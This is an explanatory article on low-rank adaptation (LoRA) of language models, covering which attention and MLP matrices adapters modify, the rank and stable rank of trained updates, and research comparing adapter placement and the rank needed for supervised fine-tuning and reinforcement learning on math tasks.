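# Which parts of a language model a low-rank adapter modifies, and which behaviors that can change

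## What does a low-rank adapter change inside a language model?

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a method for fine-tuning a large language model, which means training an existing model further to change its behavior. LoRA freezes the model's own weights and trains only an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that corrects the output of some of the model's weight matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021), largely to save memory and storage. A fully fine-tuned copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, takes up 350 GB, and every new task needs another copy. One of their adapters for GPT-3 took up 35 MB.

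Whoever trains an adapter chooses which matrices to adapt, in which layers, and how large to make the adapter. Because the matrices in a language model have different functions, this choice limits what training can change directly. Researchers can also use it to study the model. If an adapter confined to one kind of matrix can teach a model to refuse a request, that is some evidence about how the model produces refusals. The strength of that evidence depends on what the matrices do and on what a low-rank change does to one of them.

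### Inside one transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, this vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream through one set of matrices, computes something, and adds the result back through another set. The result stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score for each possible next token.

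Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. Attention moves information between token positions using four matrices, also called projections. The query matrix turns the stream at the current position into a query vector, and the key matrix turns the stream at each position into a key vector. The better the current query matches an earlier position's key, the more weight that position gets. The value matrix extracts the content that each position can pass on. The layer averages these values according to the weights, and the output matrix converts the average into a vector, which the layer adds to the stream at the current position.

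Several heads do this in parallel, each with its own slice of the matrices. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads but only 8 key heads and 8 value heads, so four query heads share each key head and value head. Each head is 128 numbers wide, which makes the keys and the values 1,024 numbers wide each. Elhage and colleagues stress that a head does two separable jobs. The query and key matrices determine which positions it draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what information it carries over from them. In a sentence about Marie Curie's birthplace, the query and key matrices might direct a head to the word "Curie", and the value and output matrices would then determine whether it carries over something about her nationality or her profession.

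The MLP works on one position at a time and moves nothing between positions. In Llama-3.1-8B it consists of 14,336 neurons per layer. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe each neuron of this type by three vectors, two for reading and one for writing. With x for the residual stream (after a rescaling step), the neuron's activation is

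Swish(gate · x) × (up · x)

where the dot stands for the dot product and Swish is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The layer then adds the neuron's writing vector, multiplied by this activation, to the stream. Stacking the vectors of all 14,336 neurons gives the three MLP projections: gate, up and down. The gate vector mostly controls whether the neuron fires at all. The up vector controls how strongly, and also the sign: if the gate is open and up · x is far below zero, the neuron subtracts its writing vector from the stream.

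What an adapter changes depends on its layer as well as the type of matrix it modifies. Gerstner and Schütze compared the reading and writing vectors of neurons in 12 models. Up to the early-middle layers, neurons tended to add more of the direction they detected, and in later layers they tended to subtract it. An MLP adapter in layer 5 therefore modifies neurons that tend to behave somewhat differently from those in layer 28.

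### The update

For each chosen weight matrix W, LoRA substitutes

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

and trains only A and B. If W takes in d_in numbers and puts out d_out numbers, then A has r rows of length d_in and B has r columns of length d_out. A squeezes the input down to r numbers, and B expands those into a correction to the output. The number r is the adapter's rank and α is a constant that sets the scale. The adapter costs r(d_in + d_out) trained numbers per matrix, whereas W itself has d_in × d_out. For the query matrix of Llama-3.1-8B that makes 8,192 trained numbers at rank 1, against 16.8 million in the matrix.

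Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so the product BA is zero and training begins from the original model. The training signal for each factor is proportional to the other factor, so if both started at zero, neither would ever change. Dividing by r keeps the size of early updates about the same at every rank. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows learning curves for different ranks that are so close together early in training that the researchers worried a bug was making their code ignore the rank setting. After training, an engineer can add BA to W and store the sum, and the resulting model runs as fast as the original.

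The rank-1 case can be worked by hand. Let W be a matrix with three inputs and two outputs, whose rows are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 0). At rank 1, A is a single vector a and B is a single vector b. Let a = (1, 0, −1), b = (2, 1) and α = 1.

- For the input x = (3, 5, 1), the original matrix gives (5, 5). The adapter computes a · x = 3 − 1 = 2 and adds 2b = (4, 2), so the new output is (9, 7).
- For x = (1, 7, 1), a · x = 0. The adapter adds nothing, and the output stays at (3, 7).
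- For x = (1, 5, 3), a · x = −2. The adapter now subtracts 2b, which turns (7, 5) into (3, 3).

The adapter reads one direction of the input, a, and writes one direction of the output, b. Its correction depends on x only through the number a · x. Because the middle entry of a is zero, changing the middle entry of x from 7 to 7,000 has no effect on the correction. A rank-r adapter is a sum of r such pairs, each with its own read and write directions.

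In a real model, researchers can record the number a · x at every token. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) did this in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*. They trained rank-1 adapters on all seven matrices in every layer of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, using worked solutions written by a reasoning model. This gave them 448 numbers per token, 192 from the MLPs and 256 from attention. One of the numbers they display was consistently large around the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider a step. They also tested steering by pushing the model along such directions to see whether its output changed accordingly, but the results were inconclusive. A number that tracks "Wait" therefore may not cause the model to write it.

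### What follows from placement

The table lists the seven matrices in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the number of parameters a rank-1 adapter would add to each, and what that adapter would directly change.

| Matrix | Inputs | Outputs | Trained numbers at rank 1 | Direct effect of an adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 | which earlier positions the current one draws on |
| Key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 | how strongly other positions draw on this one |
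| Value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 | what content a position passes on |
| Output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 | how that content enters the stream |
| Gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 | when a neuron fires |
| Up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 | how strongly it fires, and with which sign |
| Down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 18,432 | what the neuron adds to the stream |

Changing where attention goes seems to be a poor use of a small adapter. *HyperMLP* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a low-rank change to the query or key matrix can respond to only a few input directions, and changing the attention pattern across many different contexts probably takes more than that. Adjusting what a head writes is easier. Hu and colleagues had earlier measured something similar on GPT-3. On WikiSQL, a test of turning plain questions into database queries, adapters on the query matrix alone scored between 68.8% and 70.5%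 at ranks from 1 to 64. Adapters on both query and value scored between 73.3% and 73.8%, and even at rank 1 they beat a rank-64 adapter on the query matrix alone. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the gap was less than one point, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the task.

The table lists only direct effects. An adapter on the value matrix of layer 5 also changes the stream that layers 6 to 32 receive, so their queries, keys and neuron activations shift even though their weights are unchanged. An MLP adapter can therefore redirect attention in later layers, and an attention adapter can activate neurons. The earlier an adapter's layer, the more of the frozen model it can act through. This makes it hard to infer where a behavior is located from an adapter's position.

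### Comparing adapters of equal size

At the same rank, an adapter on the MLPs is about twice as large as one on attention. The table's figures add up to 26,624 trained parameters per layer for each unit of rank on the four attention matrices, and 55,296 on the three MLP matrices. Over 32 layers, a rank-256 adapter on attention has about 218 million trained parameters, and a rank-128 adapter on the MLPs has about 226 million. A fair test of placement has to compare adapters of similar size, like these two. If both had rank 256, the MLP adapter might do better just because it was larger.

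Thinking Machines Lab ran this comparison on Llama-3.1-8B and lists the two adapters at 0.25 and 0.24 billion numbers. Rounding does not explain the difference from 218 and 226 million. A likely explanation is a further adapter on the unembedding matrix, which maps the 4,096 numbers of the stream to a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists that vocabulary size for the model. Such an adapter would add 34 million numbers at rank 256 and 17 million at rank 128, and including it makes the calculated sizes match all four in the lab's table. The lab's documentation page *tinker.types.LoraConfig* shows that its training tool has a separate switch for this adapter. The explanation is a guess from arithmetic, but it hardly affects the comparison, since the two adapters are nearly equal in size with or without the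 addition.

### Rank and stable rank

The rank an engineer chooses is an upper limit, and a trained adapter may use much less of it. Any matrix can be broken down into pairs of an input direction and an output direction. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. Each pair has a singular value, which is the factor by which the matrix stretches an input along the input direction. The rank of a matrix is the number of singular values above zero. The rank-1 update worked out above has one nonzero singular value, the length of a times the length of b, or about 3.16.

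The rank of a matrix counts weak directions the same as strong ones. Stable rank gives weak directions less weight. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has rank 4 but a stable rank of 103/100, or 1.03. If all four values were equal, the stable rank would be 4.

Trained adapters often resemble the lopsided case. In *PoLAR*, Lion, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model, with rank-32 adapters and found updates with a stable rank as low as 1.06, with similarly low values across layers and datasets. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in adapters' outputs. Its experiments recorded the vector an adapter added at 40 token positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated account of the battle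 of Trafalgar. The vectors almost always lay along a single line. Those adapters had in effect learned to add one fixed direction, much like b in the worked example, with a strength that could vary with the input.

The low stable rank is partly a result of the training procedure, so it doesn't show that the tasks needed only one direction. Lion and colleagues regard it as a defect of ordinary LoRA. When they rewrote the update in a form that forces its directions apart, the stable rank of the same matrix rose from 1.06 to 5.49, and test scores improved across their benchmarks. The optimizer, the algorithm that turns training signals into weight changes, also affects stable rank. In *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026), the common optimizer AdamW produced steps of low stable rank on a small GPT-2 model, while a newer one, Muon, spread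 its steps over more directions.

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes an adapter's contribution to the residual stream as possibly having an effective rank well above r. The direct output of a single adapter cannot exceed rank r, because it is always a linear combination of the r columns of B. The adapter's effect on the stream can have a much higher effective rank several layers later, after nonlinear functions and other adapters have acted on it.

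### Full fine-tuning, SFT and RL

Adapters are usually compared with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight in the model and does not limit the rank of the change. The closest rank-k approximation of such a change keeps its k largest singular values and drops the rest, so it is always smaller than the original. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses this fact to explain why LoRA alters a model less than full fine-tuning does. The explanation assumes that LoRA training ends up near this approximation, which the method does not guarantee.

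Either approach can be used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL). SFT trains a model to reproduce given answers by adjusting its weights to make each token of an answer more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. In RL, the model generates several answers of its own to each prompt, a scoring rule gives each a reward, and training makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less so. In the RL experiments by Thinking Machines Lab, the problems were mathematical and the model was rewarded for correct results. SFT provides a target at every token, while this form of RL provides one score for a whole answer, and the two can require adapters of very different sizes.

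### The attention-only custom

Hu and colleagues note that LoRA can in principle apply to any weight matrix, but they adapted only the attention matrices. They froze the MLPs "both for simplicity and parameter-efficiency" and left adapting them to future work. In most of their experiments, they adapted only the query and value matrices. Their comparison of placements covered only attention matrices, so their preference for query and value does not show how adapting the MLPs would compare.

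Many later papers that used LoRA also adapted only the attention matrices. *LoTR* (2024), which proposes a variant of LoRA, keeps to the four attention matrices because the original work had used them. Thinking Machines Lab says Hu and colleagues recommended attention-only placement, which overstates what they wrote. Practice has since shifted. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the lab's results with a widely used training library, puts adapters on all linear layers for both SFT and RL, because the lab found that attention-only adapters learn less even with the same number of trained parameters.

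## Do adapters on MLP layers learn more than adapters on attention layers?

In ordinary transformers, adapters on MLP layers usually learn more than adapters on attention layers, even when both have the same number of trained parameters. The best evidence comes from Thinking Machines Lab, which compared the two on Llama-3.1-8B while controlling for adapter size and learning rate. Other experiments have found ties and, in a few cases, an advantage for attention, mostly where the model had little left to learn or was not an ordinary transformer.

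### The comparison at equal size

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. An adapter learns slowly if the rate is too low, and training becomes unstable if it is too high. The best rate may differ between placements, so a test at a single rate can favor the placement that rate suits. The lab avoided this by training every kind of adapter at a range of rates and comparing the best results. In its SFT runs it measured loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the correct next token. Loss reflects small improvements that a test scored only as right or wrong could miss.

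Attention-only adapters did considerably worse than MLP-only adapters, even when the two had similar numbers of trained parameters (rank 256 on attention and rank 128 on the MLPs). Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters brought no improvement. At rank 256, this increased the number of trained parameters from 0.49 billion to 0.70 billion, but the model learned about equally well.

The lab found the same order in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of this model has many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only eight of them. The lab gave every expert its own adapter, with an eighth of the total rank. But it lists adapters of matched size only for Llama-3.1-8B. In the Qwen model, the expert adapters together have far more trained parameters than an attention adapter, so size may explain part of the gap.

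Attention-only adapters also performed worst in SFT on a small set of worked reasoning problems and in RL on the competition problems in MATH. Neither task requires an adapter to store much, and in the lab's RL experiments even rank-1 adapters on all layers matched full fine-tuning. The attention adapters therefore probably didn't do worse because they had too few parameters.

### Two earlier studies

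*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) had already found that adapters on the attention layers' query and value matrices alone did not match full fine-tuning, while adapters on all the linear layers did. Its method stores the frozen model at 4 bits per weight to save memory and trains ordinary adapters on top of it. The comparison used LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, and scored the model by how much its text overlapped with reference answers. The extra adapters used little memory. In one example with a 7B model, the adapter weights took up 26 MB and the frozen model about 5 GB.

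Dettmers and colleagues concluded that the total number of adapters mattered most. But their comparison changed both the placement of the adapters and their total size, so it can't show which one mattered. They also found that rank did not affect the final score when all layers had adapters. This suggests that extra parameters may not help in that setup, but an attention-only adapter could still have been too small.

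In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on harder material, programming and mathematics instructions, for up to 16 passes through the data, using adapters of rank 16 and rank 256. Adapters on both attention and MLP layers did best, followed by MLP-only and then attention-only adapters. Adapting more matrices helped more than raising the rank from 16 to 256, and they recommended adapting all of the matrices at a modest rank such as 16.

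Their attention and MLP adapters were also close in size, although they don't present the comparison as size-matched. They left the gate matrix out of their MLP adapters, and the keys and values in Llama-2-7B are as wide as the residual stream, unlike those in Llama-3.1-8B. For each unit of rank, the attention adapter therefore had 32,768 trained parameters per layer and the MLP adapter had 30,208, yet the attention adapter learned less.

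All three studies rank attention-only adapters last, but they differ on whether adding attention adapters to MLP adapters helps. By Thinking Machines Lab's reading, *QLoRA* ranks the combination above MLP-only adapters. Biderman and colleagues report the same order, while the lab found no difference between the two. The lab also cites Biderman and colleagues for a result similar to its own, but this conflicts with the ranking in the final version of their paper.

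Biderman and colleagues' test setup may explain some of the disagreement. Their MLP adapters did not cover the gate matrix, so adding attention adapters roughly doubled the number of trained parameters. The researchers also appear to have chosen the learning rate using adapters on all modules and then used it for every placement, which could have favored the combination. More recently, *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) used adapters to store the contents of documents and, in line with the lab's conclusion, found no consistent gain from adding attention adapters to MLP adapters.

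The two older studies also differ on the effect of rank. Dettmers and colleagues saw no effect, while Biderman and colleagues saw a modest one. Biderman and colleagues think the results may differ because the studies used different training data and tests.

### A proposed explanation

Thinking Machines Lab offers a possible reason for the weakness of attention-only adapters, based on how full fine-tuning begins. For each token i in the training text, let g_i be the gradient of its log probability. This is a long list with one entry per weight in the model, and each entry gives the rate at which the log probability changes as that weight increases. A small training step on token i moves the weights by η g_i, where η is the learning rate. The log probability of another token j then changes by approximately

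η (g_i · g_j)

The dot product g_i · g_j therefore measures how much training on one token helps or hurts the prediction of another. These products, taken over all pairs of tokens, form the empirical neural tangent kernel. As long as the weights have moved only a little, the gradients stay roughly the same, and the kernel approximately determines what the model learns.

A dot product over all the weights is the sum of one part for each matrix, and larger matrices usually contribute more. In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the attention matrices hold about 42 million weights and the MLP matrices about 176 million, so leaving out the MLPs removes about 81% of the layer's terms from the sum.

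Suppose the attention part of the product is 1 and the MLP part is 4 for tokens i and j. Full fine-tuning on i raises the log probability of j by 5η, and training only the attention matrices raises it by η. Attention-only training could match full fine-tuning here with a learning rate five times as high. But suppose the attention part is 1 and the MLP part is −3 for i and a third token, k. Full fine-tuning on i then lowers the log probability of k by 2η, whereas attention-only training raises it by η. Changing the learning rate can't remove this difference, because the two kinds of training generalize from i in different ways.

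The remaining step is to show that an adapter behaves like the full matrix it sits on. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, give the necessary formula. At the first step, while B is still zero, only B receives a gradient, which is

(α/r) G Aᵀ

where G is the gradient for the full weight matrix and Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying by a random matrix in this way preserves dot products on average, apart from a constant factor. An adapter therefore roughly reproduces its own matrix's part of the kernel, and a set of adapters on every matrix starts out much like full fine-tuning.

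Even then, the match is not exact, because with the usual random starting values for A, the constant factor shrinks as the number of inputs to the matrix grows. The down matrix in Llama-3.1-8B has 3.5 times as many inputs as each of the other six, so its contribution to the kernel, relative to theirs, is 3.5 times smaller than in full fine-tuning.

This account fits the lab's main results. MLP-only adapters keep the parts of the kernel that come from about four-fifths of each layer's weights, which may be why adding attention adapters made no difference. Raising the rank of an attention adapter approximates the attention part of the kernel more accurately but cannot restore the missing MLP part. Attention adapters should lag behind MLP adapters even with the same number of trained parameters, because what matters is the number of frozen weights in the adapted matrices.

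Still, the argument shows only that attention-only training differs from full fine-tuning, not that it learns more slowly. A different kernel could suit some tasks equally well or better. The argument also applies only while the weights have barely changed, so it cannot show that a gap will persist through a long training run. Finally, it assumes plain gradient steps, whereas researchers usually train adapters with Adam or a similar optimizer, which rescales the gradients.

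Counting weights is also a crude way to estimate how much a matrix contributes. Zhang and colleagues calculated the average squared gradient that an adapter on each matrix would receive at the start of training. In Qwen3-8B, a single down matrix in an early layer accounted for 15% to 18% of the total across all 252 matrices. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an early down matrix also had the largest average, but the average for a value matrix in the first layer was 58% as large, with one-fourteenth as many weights. An attention adapter in the right layer can therefore receive a stronger training signal than most MLP adapters.

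Biderman and colleagues also found some evidence that MLPs need to change more. When they fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on code, the changes to the MLP matrices had higher rank than the changes to the attention matrices. However, a model might be able to learn the same task through different changes.

### Other tests on transformers

Several smaller comparisons of adapters matched in size support the lab's claim. The developers of PEFT, a software library for training adapters, tested it in their *Method comparison*. A rank-32 adapter on the query and value matrices reached 48.2% accuracy, and a rank-10 adapter on the MLPs with the same number of parameters did better. *Understanding Affective Adaptation in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) tested adapters on one type of matrix at a time, using emotion-related tasks. With roughly equal numbers of trained parameters, adapting any type of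 MLP matrix gave better results than adapting the attention matrices. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that MLP adapters also store more random data per parameter than attention adapters.

The advantage of MLP adapters may depend on the task. *Nonlinearity-Aware LoRA* (2026) reports results for rank-8 adapters on Llama-3.1-8B. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, attention-only adapters scored 67.8% and MLP-only adapters 72.0%. Adapting both gave 71.5%, so adding attention adapters again brought no improvement over MLP adapters alone. But on HumanEval, a programming test, MLP-only adapters scored 42.1% and attention-only adapters 43.1%, even though the MLP adapters were about twice as large at the same rank.

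Zhang and colleagues compared adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct across seven benchmarks. Attention-only adapters averaged 60.2 and MLP-only adapters 60.1, while the model without an adapter averaged 60.0. Meta had already trained this model to follow instructions, and further training improved some scores and lowered others. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the score fell from 50.4 to 44.2 with attention adapters and to 39.7 with MLP adapters. Because the averages combine gains and losses, their similarity does not mean that the two kinds of adapter learned equally well.

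A single adapter on the early down matrix with the largest gradient averaged 63.0 while training less than 1% as many parameters as ordinary LoRA. But most of its lead over both broader placements came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, where it scored 56.9. On MATH-500, a sample of competition problems, it scored 48.2 and both broader placements scored 47.4. Adapting one well-chosen matrix was enough to match them on MATH-500, which challenges the view that an adapter must cover most of the model's weights.

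*Is Attention Enough?*, a small independent study, compared attention-only adapters with adapters on all layers in Qwen3-8B. After training on math problems, the attention-only adapters averaged 90.6% on GSM8K over three runs, and the larger all-layer adapters averaged 90.1%. This gap is inconclusive under the study's preset threshold of one percentage point. The model scored 84.5% without an adapter, so the task left little room for either type to show an advantage. The study also had no MLP-only condition.

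### Learning rates can reverse the order

Before its main runs, *Is Attention Enough?* tested three learning rates on 512 training examples. At 0.0003, the adapter on all layers had a lower validation loss than the adapter on attention layers alone, 0.356 against 0.363. At 0.001, it had a higher loss, 0.374 against 0.364. Testing only at 0.001 would have made attention-only adapters look better.

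In this case the larger adapter was more sensitive to the learning rate, but attention adapters can also be the more sensitive ones. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, tripling the rate from 0.001 to 0.003 barely changed how much an MLP adapter stored, while an attention adapter of nearly the same size stored nothing at the higher rate. There seems to be no general rule about which placement tolerates high rates, so each one needs its own learning-rate search.

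Adapters are sensitive to the learning rate. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA kept improving as the rate rose, until training broke down. No other rate they tried came within 10% of the best score, whereas full fine-tuning had two or three acceptable alternatives. Their best rates were 0.0005 for code and 0.0002 for math. Zhang and colleagues used 0.00002 in their comparison of attention and MLP adapters, a tenth of the lower figure. They used a different model and optimizer, so their best rate may also have been different, but a rate that low could have hidden a difference between the two kinds of adapter.

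### Hybrid models

*Where Should LoRA Go?* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) recommends attention-only adapters as the default for hybrid language models, which replace or supplement some of their attention with recurrent components. These components carry a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier token. One such model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has 18 recurrent layers and 6 attention layers, all with MLPs. Its attention matrices make up only 4.4% of its weights.

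Borobia and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters on 2,000 GSM8K problems and then tested the model on GSM8K and other benchmarks, including HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short description. The table shows the share of correct answers for Qwen3.5-0.8B.

| Placement | Trained parameters (millions) | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 0 | 0.297 | 0.416 |
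| Attention | 1.08 | 0.398 | 0.398 |
| MLP | 5.31 | 0.383 | 0.459 |
| Recurrent | 4.43 | 0.148 | 0.451 |
| Attention and MLP | 6.39 | 0.148 | 0.416 |
| Recurrent and MLP | 9.74 | 0.203 | 0.434 |
| All three | 10.82 | 0.375 | 0.434 |

Borobia and colleagues found that attention-only adapters scored 0.398 on GSM8K, against 0.383 for MLP adapters with five times as many parameters. They used between 128 and 256 GSM8K problems, so the difference is at most four answers. On HellaSwag, the MLP adapter answered about 31 more of the 512 questions correctly. In Falcon-H1-0.5B, a hybrid model with attention and recurrent components running in parallel in every layer, the attention adapter had a larger lead on GSM8K, 0.555 against 0.508. Each result comes from a single training run at one learning rate.

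A clearer advantage of attention adapters was that they damaged other skills less. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 0.297 on GSM8K before training on general conversations, and afterward scored 0.258 with attention adapters and 0.145 with MLP adapters. This is consistent with the finding that MLP adapters learn more, because an adapter that changes the model less can both learn less from its training data and preserve more of what the model could already do.

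The recurrent adapters halved Qwen's GSM8K score but raised Falcon's from 0.383 to 0.469. Borobia and colleagues attribute this difference to how each model's layers are arranged. In Qwen, the recurrent layers feed everything after them, so changing them disturbs the later layers, whereas Falcon's two components receive the same input independently. This can't fully explain the difference, because MLP adapters also change the input to every later layer in Qwen, and they improved its score.

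The drop to 0.148 with attention and MLP adapters together is harder to explain, since each helped alone. The combined adapter could have matched the MLP-only result by leaving its attention part at zero, so the drop must come from the training rather than from a limit on what the adapter could represent. Borobia and colleagues suggest that the two parts pushed the model in incompatible directions. They also saw low GSM8K scores for this combination after training on code and conversation, but they did not try a different learning rate.

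*Auto-Features* (2026) later reported no such collapse in a larger model from the same family, Qwen3.5-4B, which has 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers. The task was to extract car features from text. Adapters on both attention and MLPs scored 64.49%, and adding adapters to the recurrent layers gave 64.54%, a difference within the measurement noise.

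## How high must an adapter's rank be to change behavior?

The rank an adapter needs depends mainly on how much information training has to store in it. In reinforcement learning on math problems, rank 1 can match full fine-tuning, and one research group got most of the improvement by training only 13 parameters. Supervised fine-tuning on a large dataset needs a higher rank, because every token gives the model something to learn.

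### Rank as a limit on information

Each unit of rank adds close to 3 million trained parameters to an adapter on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B. A network can store at most about 2 bits per parameter, so a rank-1 adapter has room for a few million bits. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a language model's loss is usually around 1 bit per token, and that the total loss over a first pass through a dataset is an upper limit on the bits needed to memorize it. Memorizing a dataset of 100 million tokens could therefore take up to about 100 million bits, which is more than a rank-1 adapter can store. A model can learn from a dataset without memorizing it, so it needs to store less than this, but how much less is an open question.

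The lab tested the effect of this limit by training adapters at ranks from 1 to 512 on two datasets, one of varied instructions and one of worked reasoning problems. Each run made a single pass through the data, and for each rank the lab plotted the lowest loss that any learning rate reached at each step. With full fine-tuning and high-rank adapters, loss fell by about the same amount each time the number of steps doubled. Lower-rank adapters followed the same curve at first, then kept learning but more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner they slowed.

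An adapter's rank matters little at the start of training and more as training uses up the adapter's capacity. A behavior change that the model learns early should therefore need only a low rank.

LoRA can fall short of full fine-tuning even when the adapter has enough capacity. On 10,000 of the reasoning problems, adapters fell behind when the lab used large batches (many examples per training step), and raising the rank did not help. The lab suspects that a product of two matrices is harder to train than a single full matrix. A similar problem may have limited Ward and colleagues' rank-1 adapters, which recovered 73% to 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a 32-billion-weight model. Their training data of roughly 10 million tokens contained at most about 10 million bits of information, and their adapter had about 10 million parameters, so it probably had enough capacity to close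 the gap.

### One bit per answer

Reinforcement learning gives an adapter much less to store. The lab used a policy gradient method, which for each sampled answer moves the weights by an amount proportional to

Adv × ∇ log p(answer)

The gradient ∇ log p(answer) is the direction that makes this answer more probable, and it depends only on the model and the sampled answer. Adv, the advantage, is the answer's reward minus the average reward of all answers sampled for the same problem. All the information about which answers are correct enters through this single number. If the advantage can take B different values, it carries at most log₂ B bits, or about one bit per answer for a right-or-wrong reward. An SFT answer may have thousands of tokens and carry a thousand times as much information.

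In the lab's experiment on MATH, the model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems. Counting one bit of information per answer, training supplied 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has about nine times that many parameters. The same calculation gives 5.3 million bits for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger model that DeepSeek trained to reason through RL alone. The lab predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce that training.

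Each reward carries at most one bit per answer. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, each reward carries only 0.47 bits, and if it never solves the problem, the rewards carry no information, so the model learns nothing. This limit applies only to policy gradient methods. An algorithm that trained a model to predict its surroundings as well as its reward could learn more from each attempt.

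Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee that training will find good values for them, so the lab also tested adapters directly. On GSM8K and MATH, rank-1 adapters on Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, over a wider range of learning rates. The lab chose Llama because Qwen's developers had included data in pretraining that improves math performance, which makes it harder to tell what RL adds. It then trained Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a larger and harder set of problems. At each rank's best learning rate, the learning curve was almost identical to that of full fine-tuning. Like the fully fine-tuned model, the models with adapters learned to write longer solutions in which they backtracked and checked their work.

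Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, confirmed that rank 1 is enough but found that accuracy can collapse at high ranks. They trained Qwen3-8B on the hardest DeepMath problems and got 79.3% accuracy at rank 1, 73.1% at rank 64 and 4.7% at rank 128. A rank-128 adapter can represent every update that a rank-1 adapter can, so the collapse must come from the training process. Kazakov and Javat used the same learning rate at every rank, whereas Thinking Machines Lab tuned it for each rank and saw no collapse at rank 128 on the same model. When Kazakov and Javat doubled the batch size, the rank-64 adapter's accuracy also fell, to 8.7%. They conclude that the safe range of ranks depends on the whole training setup.

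Their best ordinary adapter on Llama-3.1-8B reached only 2.7% on these problems. They suggest this may be related to how much text each model saw in pretraining. A simpler possibility is that Llama solved so few problems that the rewards carried almost no information.

*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) gives less support to very small adapters. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check.) Its rank-1 adapter scored 40.5, slightly below the 42.5 of an ordinary adapter. But methods that trained only vectors for rescaling parts of the model did badly, and the study concludes that RL needs a minimum of flexibility.

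### Learning from 13 numbers

That minimum can't be a simple count of parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, improved a model's math with far fewer trained numbers than a rank-1 adapter has. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces each chosen matrix W by

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V contain W's two strongest pairs of input and output directions, along with their singular values. Each P is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many matrices in the model can share. TinyLoRA can therefore only recombine directions that W already uses strongly. With full sharing, it can train as few as one number for the whole model.

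Morris and colleagues trained small adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K. With RL, training 13 parameters raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. SFT with the same parameter counts reached only 83% and 84%. They searched for the best learning rate at each size and averaged the results over three runs.

The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Training on GSM8K used three passes over 7,500 problems with four answers each, so at one bit per answer, the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. What the model learned fit into about 0.2% of that. Counting one bit per answer can show that an adapter is large enough, but it can greatly overstate the size needed.

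The model may also have learned less than the gain from 76% to 91% suggests. In a separate table, Morris and colleagues list the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure from another team's evaluation. Against that baseline, training 13 numbers added only 3.6 points. The results on harder problems are stronger evidence. After RL on difficult MATH problems, the average over six math benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 numbers and to 53.2 with 196, while full fine-tuning reached 55.2. Training 13 numbers thus gave about two-thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

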